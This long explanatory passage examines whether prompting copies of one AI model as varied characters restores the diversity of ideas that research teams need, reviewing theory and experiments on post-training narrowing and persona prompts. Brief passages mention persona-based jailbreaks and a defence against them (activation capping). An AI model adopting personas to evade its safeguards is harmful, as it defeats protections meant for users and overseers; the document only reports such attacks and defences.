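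This is why a search team may want members who are nearly always wrong. Suppose nineteen copies all make the same attempt, which works 10% of the time. A twentieth copy would add nothing, but an eccentric who is wrong 95% of the time, and whose successes are independent of theirs, would raise the team's chance to 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. In a judgment task where the team averages its guesses, the same eccentric would make the answer less accurate. If the truth is 100, and nineteen members guess 100 while the eccentric guesses 500, the average is 120. Using the median would avoid this error, but it would also ignore the eccentric on the rare occasions when only he was right.

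Including an eccentric takes few resources only if testing their proposals does too. If each test takes a week of computing and the laboratory can run only five, a strange proposal may take the place of a better one. If nobody can run a convincing test, the laboratory has to judge proposals without one. Two bacteriologists proposed as early as 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers, so for most of the following century doctors had access to the right idea but had no test that most of them trusted.

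### Members who build on one another's work

In the examples so far, a search succeeded only when one member could find the whole answer alone, but often no member can. Suppose a program takes ten hours to run. A specialist in memory cuts that to eight by changing how the data is laid out, but can do no more, and neither could ten copies of that specialist. The new layout lets a specialist in arithmetic cut the time to five hours, and that change reveals wasted memory that the first specialist can now remove.

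Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe a mathematical model of such teams. Each solver has a way of representing the problem and a procedure for searching for better solutions. When one gets stuck, another can continue from the same point. In the model, a team chosen at random from a large pool of able solvers can outperform a team of the pool's best individual performers.

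The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best one, that for every inferior solution at least one solver can improve on it, and that one solver is better on average than each of the others. A large enough pool contains many copies of that best solver, which fill the team of top performers. These copies all get stuck at the same solutions. For each of those solutions, a large enough random team will almost certainly include a solver who can improve on it.

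In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called these arguments "fundamentally flawed" and presented them as a misuse of mathematics in the social sciences. Her criticism is understandable, because the theorem's assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. They guarantee that the population can always get unstuck and that the rival team consists of clones. A university choosing between ten excellent mathematicians and ten random ones is in a different situation, because excellent mathematicians are not clones of one another.

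Hong and Page also ran computer simulations. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated and analysed them and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the simulations are not reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

In *Making the Difference*, Page offers a defence that doesn't depend on the theorem. He argues that the gain in problem solving comes from combining tools, which can do more together than separately, rather than from having a range of tools in case one fails. The example of the slow program shows that this can happen, but only observation can show how often it happens in research.

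The objection about clones also has less force here than in a debate about hiring. A laboratory with 1,000 copies of its best model has a team of clones, so the theorem describes its situation better than any university's. But a defender of internal pluralism can't simply assume the theorem's other condition, that whenever one solver is stuck another can go on. Premise 3 has to establish that one model's characters satisfy it. The differences also have to be of the right kind. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, a press release about the research, explains that diversity in the study meant differences in how people encode problems and try to solve them, not necessarily differences of race, gender, age or life experience. A persona prompt that gives a character an age and a home town may therefore leave its way of solving problems unchanged.

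### Spreading researchers over rival approaches

Members of a team can also differ in what they work on, even if they all think alike. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. They all agree that the X-ray method is more promising, so each rationally chooses it. But only model-building would have worked, so they still have not found the structure.

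Kitcher works out how the community should have divided itself. Suppose that with n researchers a method succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance that the method would work given unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra researchers. Kitcher assumes that researchers can recognise a correct answer and that at most one of the two methods can succeed. With N researchers in all, the best number to put on method 1 is:

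n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

Suppose the better method has p1 = 0.6, the worse one has p2 = 0.3, and k is 0.01. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers should put about 535 of them on the better method and 465 on the worse one. Its chance of success would then be about 89%, compared with 60% if everyone used the better method. A laboratory with only 50 researchers should put them all on the better method, because each of them adds more to the chance of success there than they would on the worse one. Dividing researchers between methods therefore helps most when the workforce is very large, as it is in the forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

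Human communities have trouble achieving this split because no one can order half the chemists to use a method they consider inferior. Kitcher suggests that vanity may produce it. If the discoverer wins a prize and everyone using the successful method has the same chance of being the discoverer, some chemists will prefer the less crowded method. In the example, roughly two-thirds would end up on the better method, and the community's chance of success would still be about 89%. This incentive can fail if a method needs a critical mass of workers, since then nobody gains by switching alone. Kitcher points out that a laboratory director can solve that problem by moving a whole group at once.

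The director of 1,000 AI copies can list rival approaches and assign copies to each, with no need for vanity or differing opinions. This weakens the sceptic's argument, because identical copies can still cover different approaches. It also weakens the case for internal pluralism, because the variety would come from the list rather than from the characters. Characters would be useful if they suggested approaches that the director had not thought of.

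Members also have to keep their different assignments after the first results come in. In a model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2010, scientists choose between two methods whose success rates they don't know. Each tries the method that currently looks better, sees some of the other scientists' results and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A run of bad luck can make the better method look worse. If everyone sees those results, they all abandon the method, and nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

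Zollman connects this with the 1954 study that discredited the bacterial theory of ulcers. A gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, but his stain does not show the relevant species well. Other researchers dispute that the wide circulation of his results did the harm. In the model, a community is more likely to settle on the better method if its members see only some of one another's results, or if they start with such extreme beliefs that a few bad results don't change their minds. If both conditions hold, they may never agree. Zollman therefore recommends diversity that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends.

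*Better than Best* explores this idea by simulating groups whose members can copy one another's solutions. Groups whose members picked at random among the solutions better than their own could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one available. Copies of one model that share a forum, as Anthropic's nine did, are at particular risk of copying the leading solution too soon, because they tend to interpret the same results the same way.

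A laboratory can reduce that risk without personas by keeping some groups of copies from seeing the others' results. Making copies stubborn is harder. A copy that considers an approach hopeless might work on it if told to, but half-heartedly, and stop at the first setback. A character who believes in the approach should persist longer, if the model can really become that character and not just an assistant reciting the character's lines.

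## Does training an assistant remove the other characters?

When a laboratory asks its best model to play a stubborn bacteriologist, it is asking a model that has been trained to be an assistant. This post-training changes the same weights that every other character depends on, and developers have little reason to preserve the model's ability to play a Victorian novelist or a dissenting physician. They have some reason to weaken that ability, because people use personas such as an "evil AI" to get around a model's safeguards.

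A persona prompt may not undo this. Users often ask assistants to play a part, so a reply from a "sceptical physicist" is most likely the Assistant playing one. If so, the laboratory's 1,000 prompts produce one researcher playing 1,000 parts. This is the concentration objection. It is decisive if post-training deletes the other characters, but much weaker if post-training only makes them unlikely, because the right prompt or enough samples should then bring them back. They might come back with some of the Assistant's tastes and habits.

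### How training shifts the weights

Marks and colleagues describe a view in which further training works like evidence about who is writing. Each example raises the weight of the writers likely to have produced it and lowers the weight of the others. In the earlier illustration, type A wrote 90% of all documents and type B wrote 10%. If A is twice as likely as B to write each training dialogue, seven dialogues cut B's weight from 10% to about 0.09%.

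Suppose B's weight has fallen to 0.1%. The technical opening, which B was 20 times as likely to write as A, now raises B's weight to only about 2%, where it used to raise it to 69%. Since B found the solution 30% of the time and A found it 1% of the time, the chance that a continuation contains the solution drops from 21% to 1.6%. But a prompt 2,000 times as likely to come from B as from A would restore B's weight to about 67% and the chance of a solution to about 20%. The laboratory could build such a prompt by combining clues, for example two independent ones that are each 45 times as likely to come from B, which together make the prompt about 2,000 times as likely.

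Even without a better prompt, 1,000 copies would produce the solution about 16 times. That is plenty for a search task but no help in a judgment task, where the other 984 answers would far outnumber those 16.

The calculation assumes that the prompt is strong evidence for B. A bare instruction to be B may be weak evidence, because a user would type the same thing to the Assistant. A page of B's working notes, with B's vocabulary and a half-finished argument, would be stronger evidence, because the Assistant is less likely to have written it. If B's weight were exactly zero, no prompt could raise it.

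Developers use far more than seven dialogues. If each one halved B's odds, a few thousand would make B too unlikely for any prompt that people could write to bring it back. Marks and colleagues think the evidence view is somewhat too strong as a description of real models. Other characters might also survive a great deal of training because the dialogues all share a format. A model can learn that A writes the Assistant's turns without changing its predictions about other text much.

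### Why raters favour the usual answer

After training a model on example dialogues, many developers train it on human preferences. People compare or rate answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this step narrows the model's output because people prefer familiar text that is easy to process. They call this preference typicality bias. Even a developer who measured human preferences perfectly would pass the bias on to the model.

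They tested the idea on a public collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether people found the more typical answer more helpful. They measured typicality by the probability that a base model gave to the text. The raters preferred typical answers, whichever of two base models supplied the probabilities. This is reasonable evidence for the bias, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, so the raters may partly have been responding to better writing.

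The mathematics is short. Suppose raters reward an answer for its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its base-model probability, so that α measures the bias. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from the base model, and β sets the strength of that penalty. The best the model can then do is:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

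If α is positive, γ is greater than 1. Among equally good answers, the second factor is constant, so the result is the same as sharpening the base model's probabilities over whole answers with a temperature of 1/γ. Suppose there are two equally good answers, one typical of A with a base probability of 90% and one typical of B with 10%. If γ is 3, the probability of B's answer falls to about 0.14%, only because it is less usual.

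The formula also allows an unusual answer to win if raters recognise that it is much better, but they can't always do so. Raters in 1960 would have marked down the bacterial explanation of ulcers as incorrect as well as strange. But γ never turns a small probability into zero, so typicality bias makes answers rare without eliminating them. How rare they become depends on γ. The ratings experiment shows the direction of the bias but doesn't measure γ in any actual assistant.

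### The Assistant's place among the characters

Lu and colleagues looked for the other characters inside trained models, in work that Anthropic describes in a post on the "Assistant Axis". They told three models with public weights, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to act as 275 characters, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost. They recorded each model's internal activity over many responses, which gave every character a position in a high-dimensional space. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find the directions along which these positions varied most.

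In all three models, the leading direction measured how much a character resembled the Assistant. Evaluators, consultants and analysts were at one end, and ghosts, hermits and leviathans were at the other. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base versions of some of the models and found a very similar axis, with human types such as therapists, consultants and coaches at the Assistant's end. So post-training seems to have placed the Assistant within a range of characters that the model had already learned in pre-training, and much of that range remains afterwards.

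The researchers then altered the activity directly while the models were writing. When they pushed it towards the Assistant's end, the models resisted requests to play a role. When they pushed it the other way, the models accepted roles more readily, and some invented human life stories and claimed years of professional experience. This suggests that an ordinary persona prompt produces a restrained version of a character and that a fuller version is available. The fuller version may not be more useful, though. A model doesn't gain knowledge by claiming 20 years of laboratory experience, and at the strongest settings the models sometimes wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever the prompt.

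The layout of the map is less encouraging for a research team, because the analysts and evaluators a laboratory would probably recruit all sit near the Assistant. The largest differences on the map are between characters like a consultant and a ghost, so they are little help in estimating how far apart two rival statisticians would be. In thousands of simulated conversations, models moved steadily away from the Assistant when the talk resembled therapy or turned to the nature of AI, but stayed firmly near it when the task was coding. Copies assigned to fix training runs are therefore likely to stay close to the Assistant unless something moves them.

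Developers may also decide to keep their models within the Assistant's normal range. The researchers devised activation capping, which limits the model's activity only when it leaves that range. This cut harmful responses to persona-based attacks by roughly half without lowering scores on tests of ability. Those tests don't show whether a capped model could still play a convincing dissenter.

Marks and colleagues report a further sign that post-training builds on what was there before. Researchers can break a network's activity into features, which are patterns that stand for particular concepts. One study found that fewer than 1% of the features it examined were specific to the post-trained model, and many of those concerned behaviour such as refusing requests. Marks and colleagues warn that reused features may be easier to interpret, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.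 A model could also keep all the concepts it needs for a character but lose the tendency to combine them.

### Text outside the Assistant's turn

Post-training does not seem to delete every character except the Assistant. Marks and colleagues find that without chat formatting, a post-trained model mostly doesn't write like the Assistant, as when Claude continued the request for a cat poem as a data file. Even with chat formatting, an assistant asked to repeat one word over and over may eventually lapse into text that resembles its pre-training data. These observations are hard to reconcile with Astral Codex Ten's claim that a post-trained model only ever simulates one character.

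The coin-flip experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the Assistant's preferred task even in a user's message, suggests the opposite. One pair of tasks was a dice problem and a program for poisoning a city's water supply. To check that the result wasn't a fluke of one pair, Marks and colleagues ran 50 versions, combining five tasks the Assistant likes with five it dislikes and swapping which task went with heads. The bias appeared in many of them.

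In a stronger case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a document, with no chat formatting, that began a list of instructions for making anthrax. It always changed the subject immediately. The character who would have finished the list is effectively gone, even outside the Assistant's turn, so developers can come close to deleting a character when they try hard enough.

They have no such objection to a dissenting physicist, so that character is more likely to survive training. The worry is that the Assistant's traits may leak into the physicist, which the laboratory would have trouble noticing. For example, if every member of the team shared the Assistant's taste for tidy problems, none of them would object to the choice of work. Marks and colleagues also expect that more post-training will give models more chance to learn new behaviour from scratch, so what holds for these models may hold less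 well for later ones.

### Which stage of training loses the variety?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that West and Potts (2025) found base models produce more diverse output than the assistants made from them. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Murthy and colleagues for a similar loss of diversity in meaning.

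Karouzos and colleagues studied when the loss happens, using the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers publish a copy from every stage of training. All of its lines start from the same base model. The Think line learns to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct line learns to answer directly. Both train on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. The RL-Zero line skips the first two stages. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

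| Line | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety in the first stage, where it imitated some 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two other models. The Instruct line learned from a wider range of sources, lost less at that stage and then lost more to the preference pairs. Typicality bias can therefore be only part of the explanation, because the Think line had narrowed before it saw any preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that training on examples can narrow or widen a model's output, depending on the model and the data, and notes that preference training has tended to shrink it. (Reinforcement learning may also increase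 exchanges between perspectives inside a reasoning trace, which these measurements of final answers would miss.)

On average, 16 answers from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct meanings, while 16 from the finished assistants contained about 1.8. On one set of school mathematics problems, the assistants' figure was 1.3. But the range of wording held steady or grew. In story-writing, the Think model used a far greater variety of words and phrases than the base model, but its stories were much more alike.

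Some of the loss was harmless, because some of the base model's variety consisted of wrong answers to problems with known solutions. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. A language model acting as judge also preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

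The base model solved 56% of the school mathematics problems on a single attempt and the Think model solved 93%, but with 16 attempts every model solved between 94% and 97%. The base model could already find nearly all the solutions, and post-training made it find them reliably. Karouzos and colleagues also cite earlier work in which base models overtook models trained with rewards once both could make many attempts. One would expect this if the training had made models more reliable but removed some rarer approaches.

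Another result suggests that the narrowing can be partly reversed. Developers started the Instruct line from the Think model after that model's large initial loss of variety, and training on broader examples recovered a median of 40% of what was lost. The new examples may have revived old characters or taught new ones, and the measurements don't show which.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem alone, but their own test of this was narrow. When they stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering, the answers became less accurate and no more varied. This rules out the reasoning format as the cause, though a different prompt might still make the answers more varied.

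### How alike are assistants from different companies?

The best-known evidence of sameness is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the study behind KQED's report on the AI "hivemind". Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored the answers' similarity with the cosine measure described earlier, on which identical answers score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

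Different models' answers were nearly as similar to one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers formed what Jiang and colleagues describe as two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". If this is right, the concentration objection applies to more than one company's assistant, and a laboratory could not avoid it just by buying a second model.

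Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these claims. They asked 15 models, most of them newer, for 50 time metaphors each, and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%. Less common metaphors included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles. (The shares for all metaphors add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several.) In 2,150 answers shared by Jiang and colleagues from their own study, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and a long tail of others, with no real second cluster. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

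Schaeffer and colleagues mainly criticize the similarity threshold of 0.8. Answers to the same request share a subject, length and tone, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how they decided which ideas were different. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues found therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even under a sampling method meant to increase variety, about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

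Neither study compares the models with human writers. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. The missing comparison matters especially for the concentration objection, because if human authors usually compare time to a river, a base model that imitates them faithfully will too, and post-training is not the cause. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open.

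Whatever the cause, a laboratory that runs an assistant on its default settings should expect many copies to give similar answers, as they did with the river metaphor. If hypotheses about a failing training run were distributed as the metaphors were, about 800 of 1,000 copies would include the same hypothesis. The copies would still produce many less common hypotheses, and the laboratory would want to know how to elicit them.

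### Reaching the unlikely answers

Raising the temperature, the obvious way to get more varied answers, works badly. Typicality bias sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, but temperature acts on one word at a time, so raising it tends to make the sentences incoherent before it changes the idea.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking an assistant for several answers at once, with their probabilities. An assistant asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time, because that joke is its most likely single answer. If it is asked for five jokes with their probabilities, its most likely answer is a varied list. Across poems, stories and jokes, *Verbalized Sampling* found that this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests, and it claims to have recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing. The stated probabilities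 may not add much. In the same experiments, a plain request for several answers achieved about 60% of the gain for stories and nearly 90% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers in one list, or slightly worse.

The time metaphors show the same pattern. Of the 750 answers, 132 listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 things the models compared time to appeared only in those lists. When a model had to give just one metaphor, it nearly always chose the river, but it could produce others once it had given that one.

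Taking many samples also brings out rare answers. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) collected about 1.1 million poems from 16 models with public weights. The poems were often repetitive for common forms and subjects, but the rare ones showed that the models had learned how to write something new. For unusual requests, their diversity approached that of human poets. The study attributes the repetition to laziness rather than a loss of ability. These results are good evidence against deletion, at least for poems.

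Research ideas may be harder to recover. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised diversity as measured by distance in meaning, and the strongest reduced the share of the commonest idea from 48% to about 34% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and many more answers became impossible to classify. (How much variety persona prompts can restore in general is a larger question.)

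A laboratory that trained its own model can also use the base model from before assistant training. The base model is less reliable on each attempt, but this matters little when the laboratory can test the results and discard the failures. It may be a poor choice for carrying out a long experiment, so the laboratory could use it to generate hypotheses and have the assistant run the experiments.

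## How much variety do prompted characters produce?

When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers contained hardly any new metaphors. But every copy was playing the same poet. A defender of internal pluralism would give each copy a different character, and several groups of researchers have now tried this. They mostly measured how much the resulting ideas or opinions varied. (Whether the answers are more often right is a separate question.)

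### Ninety-nine people against ninety-nine sessions

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026), 99 people recruited online each came up with ten fitness products, one at a time. GPT-4o did the same in 99 separate sessions. Only earlier ideas from the same person or session were visible. To avoid counting AI-generated ideas as human ones, the researchers excluded 22 other people who spent more than a tenth of their time on other screens.

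Each idea was classified by the part of fitness it serves, the psychological need it meets and the form the product takes. A portable dumbbell set for holidays, for example, counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The 28 categories (nine, nine and ten) allow 810 combinations. In some sessions the model had no persona. In others its persona was a well-known fitness innovator, such as the founder of Lululemon, or an ordinary character, such as a retired politician who once campaigned for library funding.

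| Source of ideas | Categories in 10 first ideas | Combinations in 10 sessions | Combinations in 99 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | 59 | 208 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 8.7 | 40 | 89 |
| GPT-4o, fitness innovators | 12.3 | 50 | 164 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary characters | 14.1 | 57 | 208 |

The last two columns matter most to a laboratory that plans to run 1,000 copies. Going from 10 sessions to 99 multiplied the number of combinations by about 3.5 for people and 3.6 for ordinary characters, but only by 2.3 for the model without a persona. So up to 99 members, the ordinary characters kept adding new kinds of product at about the same rate as people. We don't know whether this would continue up to 1,000, and a scheme with 810 combinations would be too coarse to tell. The researchers also left open how variety relates to usefulness, so some of the extra combinations may be bad products.

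In August 2026 Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer reasoning model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a persona, the first ideas from ten sessions covered only 4.2 categories. Since a single idea covers three, the ten ideas were almost interchangeable. Ordinary characters raised that figure to 13.1 and the number of combinations in the full set from 68 to 198. The researchers suspect that post-training for reliability has narrowed the model's default responses. If so, the other starting points are still available, since a one-line description was enough to reach them. This counts against the strong form of the concentration objection, at least for product ideas.

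### Starting in the same place and getting stuck

A group can lack variety because its members all start in the same place or because each member stays close to where it started. Deng and colleagues measured these two causes separately.

The term "knowledge partitioning" refers to the fact that each person knows only a small part of what humanity knows. A birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows the seasonal migration of birds, an idea that would not occur to most software engineers. The first idea of each session shows how far apart the members start, because nothing in the session has influenced it yet. People's first ideas differed much more than those from sessions without a persona.

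Fixation means that early ideas restrict later ones. If a model's first product is a device that tracks progress, the next few may track progress too. The researchers measured how many new categories, out of a possible three, each further idea added. The figure was 1.02 for both people and the model without a persona. So a single session explored about as widely as a single person. The model lacked variety because its sessions resembled one another, as the sceptic would predict.

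A pre-trained model seems to keep the divisions between authors' perspectives, but it doesn't use them when nothing in the prompt refers to them. In Andreas's toy encyclopedia, a network trained on unlabelled articles still learned which beliefs went together, and GPT-4o's ordinary characters started about as far apart as people did. Deng and colleagues argue that pre-training itself destroys the divisions because it teaches a model the combined output of all authors, but that seems too strong given this evidence.

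The ordinary characters made fixation worse, reducing the number of new categories per idea to 0.88. A description stays in the prompt for the whole session, so it affects the tenth idea as well as the first. To counteract this, the researchers had the model write ten short titles and revise them to be bolder and more distinct from one another before expanding them into full ideas. With this step, the figure for ordinary characters rose to 1.07. In samples of 83 sessions, ordinary characters with revision produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 for people and 152 for revision without characters.

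People who followed a similar procedure produced only 184 combinations. The researchers take this as a sign that models can follow an instruction to be different more easily than people can. But the model had to make its ideas differ from one another, while people had to make each idea as different as possible from its own first version. Someone who changed a treadmill into a diet app and a diet app into a treadmill would have followed that instruction without making the list more varied.

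### Why did ordinary characters do better than innovators?

Deng and colleagues correctly predicted that ordinary characters would do better than creative ones at producing creative ideas. They argue that texts often mention famous innovators together, so their names lead the model to similar ideas. On this view, a persona is "a sampling cue, not a transfer of human cognitive ability", and whether the person described is really creative makes no difference.

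If this is right, a laboratory gains little by choosing Einstein for his genius and should instead look for a character whose concerns nobody else on the team shares. This still supports the claim that one model contains many starting points, but it gives less support to the claim that each character reasons in its own way, because a retired politician might improve the list of fitness products without reasoning differently from the Assistant.

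The comparison is a weak test of the explanation, though. The innovators were all picked for their connection with fitness, while the ordinary characters were drawn at random from a public collection of more than 200,000 invented people and included a museum curator, a quantum physicist and an ink chemist. Their wider range of subjects could account for the result even if fame and creativity had no effect. A fairer test would use innovators from equally varied fields. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the two sets of characters had about equally varied first ideas, although the ordinary ones still produced more combinations overall, 198 against 172.

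### What do the diversity scores measure?

Many studies of prompted characters measure variety by the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. Texts about similar things get similar embeddings, but so do texts with similar wording. In an experiment by Deng and colleagues, two people suggested eating more fruit, one with a list of fruits and one without, and their suggestions had a similarity of only 0.37. The model's proposals for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

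A new voice can therefore raise the score without adding a new idea. Suppose one character proposes "a wristband that records your heart rate" and a pirate proposes "a cuff what counts the thumpin' o' yer heart". Both describe the same product, but their embeddings will probably be further apart than those of two wristbands described in the same plain style.

Category counts avoid this problem because they don't depend on the wording, but they also miss any difference that the categories don't capture. Two different running apps may count as one combination, and an ingenious product may count the same as a dull one. The counts also depend on how the categories are assigned. In this experiment a language model assigned them, and a second model given the same ideas agreed with 77% of its labels.

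Deng and colleagues say that embeddings tend to exaggerate the gap between people and models, but their appendix supports this for only one of their two embedding measures. That measure made the gap between people and the default model look 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as the category measures did, while the other made it look smaller than any category measure did.

How well the characters did also depends on the measure. Ordinary characters closed the whole gap with people when variety was measured by number of combinations. On the embedding measure that showed the larger gap, the default model scored 6.9, ordinary characters 8.5 and people 11.6, so the characters closed only about a third of it. People's more varied wording probably explains some of the rest, but nobody has established how much. The claim that ordinary characters made the ideas much more varied is therefore safer than the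 claim that they matched people's variety.

### Choosing characters who are far apart

If characters are useful because they start in different places, one could choose a set of them for their differences. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, compared several ways of choosing five characters from a pool of 997. One method, coverage, picks five that represent the pool, so that most of the other characters are close to at least one of them. Another, dispersion, picks the five whose closest pair is as far apart as possible. To find them, a program links pairs of characters, from most to least distant, until every pair in some group of five is linked.

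The researchers also had a language model write new characters. In their evolutionary method, a program picks characters far from their neighbours or in a thinly populated region, and the model rewrites each one to make it more unusual. The program keeps the new version if it is isolated enough, removes near-duplicates and repeats the process. It finally picks the five most widely separated characters from the enlarged pool. No step uses the task the characters will later perform.

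The main test was the Alternative Uses Task, in which participants think of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a tin can. The model Gemma 4 31B wrote 25 uses for each of seven objects, five per character. Moon and colleagues measured how large a region the answers' embeddings covered, and people sorted the uses by type.

| Prompt | Size of region | Kinds per valid use | Valid uses |
|---|---|---|---|
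| Task only | 1.42 | 0.29 | 98.4% |
| Five random characters | 1.54 | 0.33 | 99.3% |
| Five evolved characters | 2.53 | 0.43 | 98.5% |
| Creativity prompt, no characters | about 5.2 | about 0.50 | 96.8% |
| Creativity prompt, evolved characters | 6.11 | 0.58 | 97.9% |

Evolved characters raised the diversity of responses by 78.8% over the task-only prompt, while random ones raised it by only 8.7%. The number of kinds per valid use, which doesn't depend on embeddings, rose by about 50% with the evolved characters, so their advantage was real but smaller than 78.8%. A language model rated the evolved characters' uses slightly less useful, at 4.08 instead of 4.30 out of five.

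The random characters' small gain is surprising, since Deng and colleagues drew theirs from the same large collection and got a much larger gain. One likely reason is that Deng and colleagues used 99 characters instead of five. The tasks also differed. The margins of error that Moon and colleagues report come from repeated answers by the same sets of characters, so they don't show how well another random five would have done.

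The result for the creativity prompt counts somewhat against internal pluralism. That prompt defined a creative use and cast the model as an expert, and it produced a region about twice as large as the evolved characters did. Adding the evolved characters to it brought a further gain of 18.6%. A better description of the task therefore increased variety more than a team of characters did, though it also reduced usefulness more. The usefulness rating fell to 3.38 when the creativity prompt was combined with the evolved characters.

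The evolved characters also increased variety on five open-ended requests from the collection used in the "hivemind" study. Moon and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different answers would be as varied as the actual set. Fifty answers without characters scored 1.4, while five random characters raised the score to 2.2 and five evolved ones to 2.8. On another test, which asks for ten unrelated nouns, random characters made no real difference, perhaps because the task already requires variety.

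The answers became more varied in all 12 comparisons where the researchers replaced a representative set of characters with a widely separated one and changed nothing else. But across 14 ways of choosing characters, greater distance between the characters did not guarantee greater distance between their answers. The correlation was 0.40 on the Alternative Uses Task, with an interval that included zero, and 0.55 on the open-ended requests.

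Moon and colleagues also tried characters made of gibberish, to check that the variety came from the content of real descriptions. The model copied some of the invented words into its answers, suggesting, for example, that an object be used as a shield from "nasnorn rain". These words raised every distance-based score, even though shielding oneself from rain was not a new idea, so they were deleted before measuring. An unfamiliar accent or technical vocabulary could also raise the scores, though by less, and no simple filter would remove that effect.

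### Passing the ideas to human writers

A laboratory might use characters to suggest ideas to other researchers rather than to do the research themselves. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people who could use story ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that were rated more creative but were more alike than those of people who worked alone. All the ideas had come from the same prompt, so Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated the experiment with ideas from ten characters.

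Each character wrote 30 plots about an adventure on another planet. On a scale where identical texts score 100, two plots by the same character had an average similarity of 87.4 and two plots by different characters 82.9. Thirty plots written without a character averaged 91.0. The last figure is hard to compare with the others because the plots without a character came from an older model in 30 separate runs. Each character instead wrote its plots as a list, and asking for a list increases variety by itself.

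The most distinctive character was Carlos, a comedy-loving technology enthusiast from the Caribbean. In his plots, people were "bouncing like lunatics on air-filled streets". Wan and Kalman think embeddings easily pick up this kind of humour, so part of his score comes from his voice. But he also added a new plot event, in which travellers learn to communicate with aliens through inflatable balloon animals. The score can't separate the effect of his voice from that of his plot.

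In the second part, 97 people wrote short stories. About a third had no AI help, a third could ask for one of the characters' plots, and a third could ask for up to five. Doshi and Hauser had found that stories became more similar by 0.87 points when writers had access to one idea and by 0.72 points when they had access to five. Wan and Kalman found that similarity fell by 0.49 and 0.36 points, changes too small to distinguish from no change. In a pair-by-pair comparison, stories written with access to one plot were significantly more varied than the unaided ones, but the difference was not significant in a more cautious analysis that gave each story a single score.

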